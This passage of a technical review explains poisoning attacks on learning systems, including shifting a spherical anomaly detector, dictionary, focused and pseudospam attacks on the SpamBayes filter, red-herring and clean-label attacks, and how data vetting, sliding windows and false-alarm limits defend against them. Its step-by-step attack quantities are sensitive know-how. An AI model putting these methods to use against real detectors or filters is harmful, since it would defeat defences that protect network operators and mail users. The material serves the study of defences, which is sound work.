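| 100 | 1,732 | 6,540 | 20,029 |
| no limit | 1,718 | 6,389 | 19,086 |

To move the sphere three radii in four retrainings, the attacker has to quadruple the training set each time, with batches of 3,000, 12,000, 48,000 and 192,000 points. Each batch moves the sphere three-quarters of a radius. With ten retrainings, the attacker has to grow the training set by only about 43% each time, starting with a batch of 429 points and ending with one of about 10,600.

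Going from four retrainings to ten saves the attacker more than 220,000 points. Going from ten to a hundred saves about 14,000, and waiting any longer saves fewer than a thousand. For a detector that retrains weekly, a hundred retrainings take almost two years. An operator who retrains less often therefore makes the attacker either wait longer or send more points. Retraining after every point lets the attacker use the fewest points, but the difference is small. A shift of one radius then takes 1,720 points, compared with 1,868 with ten retrainings.

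How far the attacker can move the sphere also depends on how the points are divided into batches. With 34,401 points and ten retrainings, the growing batches move it three radii, ten equal batches move it about 2.6 radii, and sending every point before the first retraining moves it 0.97 radii.

### What the vetted start gives the defender

The first version of the model that Barreno and colleagues present has no initial data. An initial sphere determines what the detector accepts, but no points behind it count towards the next mean, as if an operator had used vetted data to set up the detector and then thrown them away. The first attack point therefore becomes the entire training set and moves the sphere a full radius. An attacker who sends one point per retraining moves the sphere three radii with 11 points, since 1 + ½ + … + 1/11 is just over 3. If the detector keeps 1,000 vetted points,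 the same movement takes more than 19,000 attack points.

Barreno and colleagues regard the result without initial data as a weakness of that version, especially for targets within one radius of the sphere, which the attacker can reach with a single point. With N initial points, the lower bound on the number of attack points becomes N(e^δ − 1), so even a short movement requires points in proportion to N.

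Doubling the number of vetted points, N, doubles every figure in the table but leaves the "impossible" entries unchanged. The distance δ has a much stronger effect because it is in the exponent. With 1,000 vetted points, an attacker needs at least about 105 attack points to reach a target a tenth of a radius outside the sphere, and about 22 million to reach one ten radii outside. The exponential bound therefore gives little protection against an intrusion that already looks almost normal. Repeated retraining also hardly matters for a target that close, since a single retraining is enough if the attacker sends 112 points.

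Barreno and colleagues note that a tightly fitted sphere is harder to attack because the attacker's progress is measured in radii. If a target lies two radii from the centre (δ = 1), halving the radius puts it at four of the new radii (δ = 3) and raises the lower bound on the number of attack points from 1,718 to 19,086. To get the same protection by enlarging the initial training set instead, experts would have to vet about 11,100 points rather than 1,000. But a smaller sphere also leaves more normal points outside, which causes more false alarms.

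In the formula, N is the number of points in the training set when the attack begins. If a detector starts with 1,000 vetted points and accepts another 9,000 benign ones before the attack, N is 10,000, and the attacker needs ten times as many attack points as against the vetted set alone. Experts approved only the first 1,000 points, and the current model accepted the rest. The vetted set matters most when an attack starts early, before much other data has accumulated. The calculation also assumes that the vetted set is benign, since a contaminated one could place the first sphere closer to the target.

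### How realistic the assumptions are

Nelson deliberately gave the attacker every advantage, so the result is also a lower bound for weaker attackers if the detector follows the model's rules and no other data help push it towards the target. Nelson called this a positive result because it shows that a mean that excludes outliers is hard to poison as long as it keeps accumulating data.

Kloft and Laskov call it "too pessimistic" to assume that the attacker controls all the data once the attack begins, because a detector in use also receives normal traffic. Under the formula, attack points must make up at least 1 − e^(−δ) of the final training set to move the sphere by δ radii, which is 63% for one radius and 95% for three. Few attackers could supply so much of the traffic on a busy network. If normal points keep arriving around the original centre, and the detector accepts them, they also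 pull the mean back. Barreno and colleagues suggested extending the model by adding such data at every retraining.

The assumption of total control leaves normal traffic out of the model, and so hides another difficulty for the attacker, which is that moving the sphere makes the detector flag normal traffic. When the sphere has moved one radius, its centre lies on the surface of the original sphere, and a normal point can be inside the moved sphere only if it lies on the target's side of the original centre. If normal traffic is spread evenly around that centre, the detector will flag at least half of it. Once the sphere has moved more than two radii, it no longer overlaps the original one, and the detector will flag every point that it used to accept. An operator would very probably notice this well before the sphere had moved three radii, and could stop the retraining.

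These false alarms also weaken the normal data's pull on the mean, because self-filtered retraining excludes any normal point that the detector flags. As the attack progresses, less normal traffic is left in the retraining data to pull the mean back. An operator who retrains without checking the alarms may therefore get less protection from normal traffic than its volume suggests.

The assumption of perfect memory is a more serious problem for the defender, because the protection depends on it. Every point in the training set slows the detector's response to legitimate changes in the traffic as well as to attacks, and Nelson concluded that this makes the detector considerably less useful. Kloft and Laskov go further and say that remembering everything essentially defeats the purpose of a detector that learns as it runs. They point out that the detector can keep a running mean instead of storing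 the points, so storage is not the problem.

Suppose normal traffic shifts by half a radius and stays there, and a detector with N training points accepts all of it. After K new points, the centre has covered a fraction K/(N + K) of the distance. To cover 90% of the distance, the detector needs nine times as many new points as it started with, which is 9,000 if it started with 1,000 and 900,000 if it started with 100,000.

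If normal traffic drifts steadily in one direction, the mean of all the data since the start lags behind the current traffic by at least half of the total drift. By the time the traffic has drifted two radii, a typical normal point therefore lies on or beyond the surface of the sphere. With a large vetted start, this happens after a drift of little more than one radius, because the centre barely moves when the first training set is much bigger than everything that has arrived since. From then on the detector rejects most normal traffic and no longer learns from it, so it cannot catch up unless the operator removes old points from the training set or has experts vet a new one.

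## What happens to that protection when old data are dropped

A detector usually follows changing traffic by keeping a fixed number of points, W, and replacing an old point with each new one it accepts. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how many points an attacker needs against such a detector, and they extended the analysis in a technical report and in their 2012 journal paper. They found that this number grows linearly, no longer exponentially, with the distance the attacker has to move the detector. A steady supply of benign traffic can still stop the attack, but this protection hardly depends on the size of the vetted initial set.

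In other respects the detector follows Nelson's rules, with a fixed radius R, and it retrains after every point.

### Four rules for dropping a point

When a new point x replaces an old point x_old, the centre c moves to

c + (x − x_old)/W.

Kloft and Laskov consider four ways of choosing the point to drop:

- **Oldest-out** drops the point that has been in memory longest.
- **Random-out** drops a stored point at random.
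- **Nearest-out** drops the stored point closest to the new one.
- **Average-out** behaves as if one stored point lay exactly at the current centre and dropped out. The detector needs to remember only the centre, which moves to c + (x − c)/W.

Average-out is the easiest to analyse. As before, the attacker's best point lies on the surface of the current sphere, in the direction of the target. It is one radius from the centre, so it moves the centre by 1/W radii. The next point does the same from the new position. After i attack points, the displacement is therefore

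δ = i/W.

With W = 1,000, an attacker needs 3,000 points to move the sphere three radii, because every new point has weight 1/W no matter how many came before it.

Random-out gives the same result on average, because the expected position of a randomly chosen stored point is the mean of all of them. Oldest-out is worse for the defender, as Kloft and Laskov's update formula shows, although they treat it as similar. At first, every attack point replaces a vetted one. The attack point is one radius ahead of the current centre, and the vetted point is, on average, at the original centre, δ radii behind. Each replacement therefore moves the sphere by (1 + δ)/W radii, so the attack accelerates as δ grows. After W points the sphere has moved e − 1, or about 1.72, radii. From then on, attack points replace earlier attack points, and the speed settles at about two radii per W points.

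The table below shows roughly how many attack points an attacker needs when they supply all new data and the detector starts with 1,000 vetted points.

| Rule | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 | δ = 3 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never drop a point | 105 | 1,720 | 19,100 | 22 million |
| Average-out, or random-out on average | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Oldest-out | 95 | 690 | 1,670 | 5,170 |

The rules hardly differ for a target a tenth of a radius outside the sphere. Dropping old data mainly helps an attacker whose target is far from normal traffic, where the exponential bound gave the most protection.

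### How the vetted data fade

Under average-out, each new point multiplies the weight of all earlier points by (1 − 1/W). After i new points, the vetted data account for a fraction (1 − 1/W)^i of the centre, which is roughly e^(−i/W). That is 37% after W new points, 5% after 3W and less than 1% after 5W. Under random-out, the expected share of vetted points still in memory falls at the same rate. Under oldest-out, it falls linearly and reaches zero after W new points. If the detector never drops anything, 1,000 vetted points make up a quarter of the data after 3,000 more have arrived.

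Vetting more data does not help much unless the window grows too. If experts check 10,000 points for a detector with W = 1,000, the first centre is more accurate, but an attacker still needs only 1,000 points to move it by one radius under the average-out rule.

Benign new data push the vetted points out of memory as quickly as attack data do, so the vetted set and its protection can be gone before any attack begins.

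### Why dropping the nearest point does not help

Nearest-out, in which each new point replaces its closest neighbour, seems to offer more protection. A cluster of attack points should mostly replace one another, leaving the vetted points elsewhere in place. Kloft and Laskov expected this rule to be harder to attack, and it is in a space with few dimensions.

The attacker gains most by placing a point far ahead of the one it replaces, in the direction of the target. A new point replaces the stored point nearest to it. The region closer to one stored point than to any other is called that point's Voronoi cell. For each of the W cells, the attacker finds the position inside the sphere that lies furthest ahead of the stored point, then sends the best of these W points. Standard optimisation software can solve these problems efficiently.

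The attack's speed therefore depends on the size of the cells. Kloft and Laskov estimate it by treating the cells as W small balls of radius ρ that fill the sphere. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so Wρ^d ≈ R^d and

ρ ≈ R · W^(−1/d).

With 100 stored points in two dimensions, ρ is a tenth of R, and the attacker can gain only about a tenth as much from each attack point as under average-out. With the same number of points, ρ is about three-quarters of R in 16 dimensions and about 95% of R in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbour is usually far away, so the attacker can replace that neighbour with a point much nearer the target.

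The estimate describes an average cell and assumes that balls can fill a sphere without gaps, which they cannot, so Kloft and Laskov also ran simulations. They drew 100 points from a bell-shaped distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions, then added 500 attack points. The sphere moved at a roughly constant speed in every case. Its total displacement was comparable to that of a detector that never drops data when there were few dimensions, but with many dimensions it moved even faster than under average-out. Adding dimensions beyond the number of stored points gave the attacker no further advantage.

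As the sphere moves, the cell of a stored point can end up entirely outside it. No acceptable new point can then replace the stored one, so that point, even if it is a vetted one, stays in memory permanently and holds the centre back. To prevent this, the attacker replaces any point that is about to become unreachable, even if another choice would give more immediate progress.

### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

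So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Kloft and Laskov next let each new point come from the attacker with probability ν and from benign traffic otherwise. They use average-out and assume benign traffic has its mean at the original centre. For now, they also assume the detector accepts every benign point, however far the sphere has moved.

An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/W radii. A benign point pulls it back by δ/W radii on average, because benign traffic is centred δ radii behind. The pull grows as the attack progresses, until the two effects cancel out:

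ν = (1 − ν)δ, so δ = ν/(1 − ν).

Starting from zero, the expected displacement after i new points of either kind is

[1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/W)^i] · ν/(1 − ν).

The expression in square brackets rises towards 1 but never reaches it, so the expected displacement stays below ν/(1 − ν) however long the attack lasts. This limit is about 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of the data and 0.25 for one with 20%. An attacker needs at least half the data to move the sphere a full radius, and three-quarters to move it three radii.

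The ceiling does not depend on the number of vetted points or the size of the window. Benign data that keep arriving limit how far the sphere can move, and the initial points only affect how long the attack takes. A detector that never drops data has the same ceiling but approaches it more slowly. With ν = 5% and 1,000 initial points, it gets 95% of the way there after about 22,400 new points, compared with about 3,150 for average-out with W = 1,000.

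Kloft and Laskov call this ceiling "a much stronger security guarantee" than the exponential bound. It is stronger in that an attacker cannot exceed it, however long the attack lasts. But the exponential bound covers an attacker who supplies all new data, and the ceiling gives no protection against that attacker, since ν/(1 − ν) grows without limit as the attacker's share of the data, ν, approaches 1.

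The ceiling applies to the average over many possible runs, so a single run can exceed it. For W = 1,000 and ν = 5%, Kloft and Laskov's variance bound allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, almost half the ceiling. An attacker who needs to succeed only once could wait for a favourable fluctuation. With W = 100,000, the standard deviation is at most 0.0024. Their simulation with that window and the same ν closely followed the predicted curve over 500,000 new points.

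A more serious weakness is that the model spreads attack points evenly through the traffic. Suppose a server receives 14,500 benign requests a day and an attacker adds 763, which is 5% of the total. If the attack points are spread evenly, they can move the sphere by at most about 0.053 radii on average, but if they reach an average-out detector with W = 1,000 one after another, they move it 0.76 radii. The protection therefore holds only if the attacker's share stays low over every stretch of traffic long enough to replace much of the window, not just over the day as a whole.

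### Limiting false alarms and returning to a safe state

In practice, self-filtered retraining rejects more benign points as the sphere moves, which weakens their pull on the centre. To stop this process from running away, Kloft and Laskov add a limit α on the share of benign points that the detector may reject:

1. The operator trains the detector on clean data and saves its centre as a safe state.
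2. While the detector learns, the operator estimates how much benign traffic it rejects.
3. If the share is at most α, learning continues.
4. If the share exceeds α, the detector returns to the saved centre, and the attacker has to start again.

In the technical report, the detector also stops learning for a while after returning to the safe state.

The limit changes the balance between attack and benign points in two ways. Up to a fraction α of benign points no longer pull the centre back, so the pull is weaker by a factor of up to 1 − α. The remaining benign points may also be off-centre, because the sphere mostly excludes those on the side away from the target. This can help the attacker by up to α radii per accepted window of benign data. In the worst case, the balance becomes

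ν + α(1 − ν) = (1 − ν)(1 − α)δ,

which gives a ceiling on the expected displacement of

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For ν = 5% and α = 1%, the ceiling is 0.0595/0.9405, or about 0.063, compared with 0.053 when no benign points are rejected. The false-alarm limit thus keeps the ceiling close to its earlier value for a realistic detector, which can reject benign data.

The vetted data still matter after they have left the window, because the detector returns to a safe state, the centre they produced, whenever an attack causes too many false alarms. If the initial data were contaminated, fresh benign traffic would gradually correct the misplaced centre during ordinary operation, but each reset would undo the correction.

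The radius lasts even longer because the detector does not update it. In the experiments, Kloft and Laskov chose it so that the sphere excluded only 0.1% of benign data. An attacker who placed a few extreme points in the initial set could cause the operator to choose a larger sphere, and new benign traffic would never shrink it.

The proof also requires benign traffic to stay centred on the starting point and be symmetric along the line towards the target. Without symmetry, a reset could itself move the centre towards the target on average. Kloft and Laskov note that symmetry can fail when the detector uses a kernel, but their bounds still matched the experiments well.

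Finally, the operator has to know which rejected points were benign. Counting every rejected request as a false alarm would include real attacks, and counting none would mean that a reset is never triggered. Kloft and Laskov propose storing new training data, for example for 24 hours, and letting the detector learn from them only once there are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. Shuffling the stored data before training could also weaken a burst of attack points. But the estimate still needs examples that the operator has good reason to consider benign.

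### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on requests to a web server at the German research institute Fraunhofer FIRST. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and drew 2,950 at random as benign data. They used Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer defences, to generate 69 attack instances from 20 classes. They adjusted these to resemble the ordinary requests in everything except the harmful content.

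The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. There are 256³, or nearly 17 million, possible sequences, but 250 directions captured 99% of the variation in samples of 1,000 requests. Even 250 dimensions are enough that nearest-out offers little protection.

In the first poisoning experiment, the attacker supplied all new data to a nearest-out detector with W = 250. For each of the 20 attack classes, Kloft and Laskov took one attack instance and added poisoned requests until the detector accepted it. Every attack succeeded after overwriting at most 35% of the initial points, or about 88 requests.

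The sphere moved about half as fast as the theory for average-out predicts, partly because the poisoned requests only approximate the ideal attack points. Finding the sequence of bytes that best matches a desired point is computationally hard, so Kloft and Laskov joined pieces of ordinary requests in suitable proportions. The result can be conspicuously long, but an attacker can hide it in a part of a request that the server ignores.

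These attacks needed few points mainly because the targets were already close to normal traffic. In a related measurement with 1,000 training points, the typical distance from the sphere ranged from 0.058 radii for the nearest attack class to 0.179 for the furthest. At such distances, a detector that never dropped data would have done little better. By the formulas for an attacker who supplies all new data, moving a sphere with 250 initial points by 0.18 radii takes 45 points under average-out and about 50 if nothing is dropped. The experiment confirms that the attack is practical, but it does not show how much protection a detector loses by using a fixed window when targets are further away.

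Kloft and Laskov then used ν = δ/(1 + δ) to calculate the share of traffic an attacker would need for each class. The share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. It was below 10% for five classes and at least 13% for the other 15.

Simulations with average-out closely matched the predictions. For the most distant class, an attack on Microsoft's web server software, the predicted critical share was 15.2%. The attack on the training data failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest class, with a predicted share of 5.5%, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

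Kloft and Laskov argue that generating this much traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a busy site. But the server they studied was not especially busy. It received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would have needed to add roughly 840 a day to reach a share of 5.5%, or 2,600 to reach 15.2%. With W = 1,000 and a share of 16%, the formula predicts success against the most distant class after about 3,300 new requests, about 530 of them from the attacker. If legitimate requests arrived at the server's normal rate, that would take less than five hours.

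To find a practical false-alarm limit, they also ran poisoning attacks that made up different shares of the traffic and tested each position of the centre on 500 benign requests held out of training. Based on the highest false-alarm rates observed, they chose α = 0.5% as a limit that would not constantly interrupt learning.

With that limit, the theoretical guarantee covers attackers with up to about 5.0% of traffic for the nearest class and 14.8% for the furthest, slightly less than the original critical shares. An attacker with a larger share may need to move the sphere so little that hardly any benign traffic falls outside it. The limit therefore works better against large displacements, which push out much more benign traffic, than against attacks that already look nearly normal.

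### Adapting and resisting

Kloft and Laskov suggest a larger window as a compromise. It makes the detector harder to poison but slows legitimate adaptation by the same factor. Under average-out, no accepted point can move the centre by more than 1/W radii, whoever sent it. The detector can therefore follow benign traffic only if the traffic drifts by no more than about one radius per W points. This is also the fastest that an attacker who supplies all the data can move the centre.

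The fixed window is still much better at following honest changes than permanent memory. With 1,000 initial points, permanent memory needs 9,000 new points to cover 90% of a sudden shift in benign traffic. With W = 1,000, average-out needs about 2,300 and oldest-out needs 900. With W = 100,000, average-out would need about 230,000.

Drift also makes the safe state less useful. Traffic may move so far that the original centre would reject more benign points than the false-alarm limit α allows. If an attack then triggers a reset, the detector returns to a state that already exceeds that limit. It cannot resume learning under the false-alarm rule until the operator supplies a newer safe state, which also needs vetting because a recent copy of the detector may already contain poison.

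A similar choice arises when face-recognition systems update their stored record of a user's face. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) studied systems that start with images taken at enrolment and add new ones that are similar enough to those already stored. Their main update rule keeps all images, but they also tested a version that gives recent images more weight, expecting this to speed up poisoning.

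The simulated attacker wears a series of specially coloured glasses that make their face look to the system like a mix of their own and the real user's. The system adds these images to the user's record until it accepts the attacker without glasses. The attack succeeded in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten added images when the attacker knew the recognition network, and in about 15% of cases when they did not. The attacker also tries to keep the system working for the real user, who might otherwise enrol again and replace the poisoned record with a clean one.

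To detect attacks, Lovisotto and colleagues checked whether successive updates kept moving the record in the same direction. This caught more than 99% of attacks after two added images. However, a user's appearance can also change consistently, for example with age or facial hair. When the researchers included such changes and set the detector so that it missed attacks as often as it wrongly flagged legitimate updates, both error rates were between 7% and 14%, depending on the kind of change.

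## What expert vetting establishes and where it fails

The calculations for the spherical detector all start with clean data, either N benign points or a centre computed from them. To get the protection they describe, an operator has to find such data, usually by having people check it. How thorough the check must be depends on what the data is for.

### Three purposes of a clean first set

The most basic purpose of vetting the initial data is to make the first model reject the attacker's target. If the model accepted it, the attacker could send the harmful input without poisoning the training data. Barreno and colleagues, in their 2006 paper, and Nelson, in his thesis, both assume that the detector starts out classifying the target as an anomaly.

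A vetted set can also outweigh later data, as the N initial points do in the lower bound N(e^δ − 1).

Finally, vetted data can be used to test a detector after it is retrained. The 2006 paper suggests a special test set made up of known intrusions, variants of them and random points that resemble them. If a retrained detector misclassifies an unusually large number of these, an attacker may have poisoned its training data. The test examples never have to enter the training set, so they don't need to be numerous enough to outweigh the attacker's data, but their labels must be right.

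Data that serve one purpose may be useless for another. A hundred known intrusions make a reasonable test of an anomaly detector, but they include no normal data for it to average. If the detector instead starts with a million ordinary requests, new data can't easily shift its average, but those requests can't show whether it still catches intrusions.

Researchers writing from 2006 to 2010 mostly assume that vetting has succeeded and say little about how to do it. The 2006 paper refers to "initial non-adversarial data". In their 2010 paper, Kloft and Laskov place the first centre at the mean of normal traffic, and they say only in the 2012 version that the data behind it were innocuous. There they argue that the data already on a web server can be assumed secure, while it is hard to stop an attacker from adding more later. Barreno and colleagues come closest to describing a check in *The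 security of machine learning*. They assume that the learner can get true labels, for instance because people classify the training set by hand or observe what each input does to a test system.

An expert can establish that the labels are correct by looking at the examples, but the examples may not show whether an attacker influenced their selection. Checking for that influence requires knowing where the examples came from. Some detectors start without either check. Huang and colleagues point out that the PCA detector that the Boiling Frog attack targets learns without labels but still assumes that its training data is non-malicious.

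### How clean the first set has to be

For a detector that uses a mean, assuming that the initial data is "predominantly benign" rather than "benign" does not limit how far the centre can be displaced, because the displacement depends on the distance of the bad points as well as their share. If a fraction η of the initial points lies L radii from the benign centre, all in the same direction, the centre starts out displaced by ηL radii. One bad point among 1,000, a contamination of 0.1%, moves the centre by three radii if it lies 3,000 radii away. After training, an attacker needs about 19,000 points to move the centre that far.

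The difference arises because self-filtered retraining keeps out anything more than one radius from the current centre, but only once a first model exists. Only the people who check the initial set filter it, so excluding extreme points is the most valuable thing they do. It is also the easiest, since anyone who sorts the points by distance from the median will see one that is 3,000 radii out.

The choice of features can also help. Kloft and Laskov scaled every web request's feature vector to the same length so that long requests would not count for more. The features are counts, which can't be negative, so no two vectors can then be further apart than √2 times that length. A single request among 1,000 can therefore shift the mean only slightly.

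Less extreme contamination is harder to see but still helps the attacker. Suppose the attacker plants 50 of the 1,000 initial points one radius from the benign centre, in the direction of the target. The centre then starts 0.05 radii closer to the target. If the target is three radii outside the sphere, the minimum number of later attack points falls by about 980, from 19,086 to about 18,106.

Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that studies how procedures behave when some of the data are bad, offers a more precise vocabulary. Its standard model describes the data as a mixture

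(1 − ε)F + εG,

where F is the well-behaved source that the analyst has in mind and G is an unknown source that may be as harmful as possible. The breakdown point of a procedure is the smallest share ε at which G can push the result arbitrarily far. For a mean it is zero, because in a dataset of any size one sufficiently distant point is enough. John Tukey warned in 1960, in a passage that Nelson quotes, that "even mild deviations often have much larger effects than were anticipated".

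The median has a breakdown point of one half. If 499 of 1,000 numbers are bad, the two middle values still lie within the range of the 501 good ones, however large the attacker makes the bad ones. With one more bad number, the attacker can move the median as far as they like.

A high breakdown point limits the damage bad data can do but doesn't eliminate it. If a fraction η of the data is bad and lies entirely on one side, the median moves to the 0.5/(1 − η) quantile of the good data. For bell-shaped data, 5% contamination moves it by about 0.07 standard deviations, 20% by 0.32 and 40% by 0.97. Even when the data is clean and bell-shaped, a median needs about 57% more data than a mean to be equally precise.

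A median does not make retraining safe by itself either. If a system starts with 1,000 vetted points and then accepts every new point, an attacker who adds 1,000 more controls half the data and can move the median anywhere. The median mainly protects the initial set, which no model has filtered, while the filter limits the effect of each later point. Antidote, the median-based detector that did better against the Boiling Frog attack, had both protections.

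Kearns and Li's limit gives a different measure of how clean the data must be. For a learner to reach a target error of ε, the corrupted share must be below ε/(1 + ε). For example, suppose 95% of inputs are of a common kind that the learner already understands, and 5% are of a rare kind that may be harmful or harmless. Among 20 honest examples, one on average is of the rare kind. If an attacker adds one rare example with the opposite label, the learner has one example of each label and can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it misjudges 5% of all inputs. The attacker supplied one of the 21 examples, or 4.8%. In general, if the attacker's share is β, the two labels are equally common among the rare examples when β = (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε).

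A "predominantly benign" initial dataset can still contain too many bad examples. If it is 95% benign, it can't guarantee even a 5% error rate. For a detector that may misjudge only one input in 1,000, the limit is one bad example in 1,001.

Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee that a particular learner will cope, since Kearns and Li describe what no learner can overcome in general. As Barreno and colleagues note, some classes of learner can tolerate contamination up to the limit, but not every learning system fits the framework behind it. The attack in the example also depends on a false label, so an expert who corrected every label would defeat it.

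### How correctly labelled spam disables a spam filter

Spam stuffed with ordinary words teaches a filter to block legitimate mail, even if every label is correct. Nelson calls this the dictionary attack. The messages are unsolicited, come from a stranger and may include normal advertising, so a careful person will label them as spam.

He explains how the attack works in SpamBayes, which gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Suppose a word occurs in s of the S spam messages in the training set and in h of the H legitimate ones. The filter first calculates

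p = (s/S) / (s/S + h/H),

and then pulls the result towards 0.5 in case the word is rare:

q = (0.5 + np)/(1 + n), with n = s + h.

To classify a new message, the filter uses up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. A statistical test combines these scores into one score for the message. By default, the filter labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

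Now suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages that each contain the whole dictionary. The formulas give these changes in word scores:

| The word's earlier appearances | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.995 |
| 1 legitimate message | 0.250 | 0.985 |
| 10 legitimate messages | 0.045 | 0.905 |
| 2,500 legitimate and 500 spam messages | 0.167 | 0.191 |

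The vetted mail protects common words, because thousands of earlier examples outweigh 101 new ones. But most words in a language are rare, and the vetted set contains little or no evidence about them, so even a large set can have almost no weight where the attacker adds data. A word that had never appeared in the vetted mail had no effect on classification before the attack, but is strong evidence of spam afterward.

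Nelson traces the weakness to two assumptions in the filter. The filter scores each word separately, so an attacker can put all the attack words in one email without weakening the effect of any of them. It also considers only the words a message contains, which gives rare words a large influence when they occur.

Nelson tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on mail from the energy company Enron with spam added. The first training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. After 101 attack messages, the filter misclassified 18% of legitimate mail if the attacker used the 98,568 words of a standard English spelling dictionary. It misclassified 37% if the attacker used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings, and 96% if a simulated attacker could include every possible word. These figures count "unsure"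 as a mistake, because a user who must search through a folder of unsure messages gains little from the filter. Nelson concludes that at this point most users would have no reason to keep using it.

He repeated the experiment with 2,000 initial messages, three-quarters of them spam, and found that the size of the training set and the share of spam in it made little difference. The attacker's share mattered, and 1% of the smaller set is only about 20 messages. Barreno and colleagues also tested inboxes of about 1,000 messages. With 1% contamination, the filter still recognised 66% of legitimate mail after an attack with the spelling dictionary and 47% after one with Usenet words. Vetting ten times as much mail thus seems to force the attacker to send roughly ten times as many messages, a much smaller increase than the exponential bound for distant targets suggests.

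The attack also shows that "predominantly" depends on whether one counts emails or words. With 204 attack messages, the attacker controls 2% of the emails. But by Nelson's count, those messages, built from the spelling dictionary, contain seven times as many words as all the original mail, so about 88% of the words in the training set come from the attacker.

Emails that contain a whole dictionary are easy to spot by their length. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate emails in the collection had more than 5,000 words or other tokens, although its creators had removed many attachments. Nelson points out that an attacker can split the dictionary across several emails, but with a limit of 5,000 words, each copy of the spelling dictionary would take 20 emails, and 101 copies would take about 2,000. A length limit would therefore make the attack far more conspicuous, though it would not stop it.

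However, a reviewer can't judge whether a filter should learn from an email without understanding how the filter uses words. A reviewer asked only whether a dictionary email is spam will correctly say yes and add it to the training data. Nelson also found real emails that looked like attack messages, with many rare words and no advertising, so some mail of this kind may get into a training set even when no one is attacking the filter.

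### Poison that looks normal

An attacker who wants to block one particular message can guess some of the words it will contain, such as the names of a competitor's products and staff, and put those into spam instead of a whole dictionary. Nelson calls this the focused attack. When the simulated attacker knew half the words in the target message, 101 attack emails made the filter misclassify it more than 90% of the time. These emails are about as long as ordinary ones, and again their correct label is spam. They have little effect on how the filter classifies other mail, so even a test of each message's effect on accuracy, such as the RONI defence, can easily miss them.

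Some messages have no clear correct label. Nelson's "pseudospam" combines the header of a spam email, which contains technical details about its origin, with text from a newspaper, a book or someone's legitimate mail. The text advertises nothing, so some users will not consider the message spam. If they file it as legitimate, the filter learns to associate the header with legitimate mail and is more likely to let through the attacker's later advertisements, which use the same header. By controlling less than 10% of the training data, the attacker raised the share of target spam that got past the filter from about 10% to almost 90%. Nelson considers this scenario less compelling than the dictionary attack because it requires people to accept the messages as legitimate, but a reviewer who judges by content alone has good reason to accept them.

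Genuine malware can mislead a learner too. Nelson describes the "red herring" attack, as do Barreno and colleagues. Newsome, Karp and Song published it in 2006 against Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise computer worms from samples. The attacker adds irrelevant features to every training sample, and the system learns to treat them as a necessary part of the worm. The attacker then leaves them out and evades detection. An analyst who labelled each of those samples as malicious would have been right. In a related attack on another part of Polygraph, the attacker adds features of normal traffic to real worms so that the system starts to block normal traffic.

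A learner can pick up the wrong lesson from correctly labelled data even without an attacker. Barreno and colleagues cite work by Mahoney and Chan on a widely used test collection for intrusion detectors, produced for the American defence research agency DARPA. Accidental artefacts in the collection allowed a detector to tell intrusions from normal traffic by features that had nothing to do with the intrusions. Checking the labels would not have revealed this. A reviewer would have had to ask which differences between the two classes a learner might use.

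Image classifiers have the same weakness. A neural network classifies an image by internal features that people can't see, and small changes to the pixels can alter these features considerably. An attacker can therefore modify a photograph of a dog, correctly labeled "dog", so that it still looks like a dog but its internal features resemble those of a particular photograph of a fish. Training on the modified photograph may lead the network to classify that fish as a dog. Researchers call this a clean-label attack, and inspecting the picture more closely does little to detect it.

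### Data that change after the check

A reviewer's approval applies only to the exact data the reviewer saw. This is not a problem if the operator trains on a saved copy of that data. But some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. Suppose experts check and approve every image on such a list. A year later, the owner of one website lets its domain name lapse, and someone else buys it and puts different images at the old addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that receives some images that no expert has checked, with labels that were approved for the original images.

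The publisher can guard against this by listing a cryptographic hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Users then discard every file that no longer matches its hash. This also removes images that a website has only resized or recompressed, so the dataset shrinks over time. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the experts approved, so a file that was already poisoned when they approved it will still pass the check.

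An attacker can exploit timing even when the publisher distributes copies. If the attacker knows when someone will take a snapshot of a website that anyone can edit, a harmful edit needs to survive only until then. The site's volunteers may remove the edit within minutes, but the snapshot will still contain it.

### How much reviewers can catch

Few organisations can have experts read an entire training set, so they check a sample. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a reviewer has to read 299 randomly chosen items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned item. If 0.1% is poisoned, the reviewer has to read 2,995. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises poison on sight. A reviewer who recognises only half of it needs a sample twice as large, and a larger sample doesn't help one who recognises none. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against crude poisoning but almost no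 evidence against poisoning that looks normal.

Finding one poisoned item also leaves the rest in place. Suppose reviewers read all 10,101 messages in the dictionary example and remove 91 of the 101 attack emails, or 90%. A word that appeared in ten legitimate messages then scores 0.50, so the filter ignores it. That is far better than the 0.905 it would have scored without the review, but the filter has still lost a useful sign of legitimate mail. A word that appeared in only one legitimate message scores 0.87 and still counts as evidence of spam.

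Such averages can mislead because reviewers don't miss items independently. Messages from one campaign tend to resemble each other, so a reviewer is likely to catch nearly all of them or almost none. A reviewer who understands the first dictionary email can search for the others and remove them, while one who mistakes pseudospam for ordinary mail will probably accept every copy. It makes sense to measure reviewers separately on each kind of poison, including kinds with correct labels, since an overall detection rate may reflect only the easy cases.

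### Doing without vetted data

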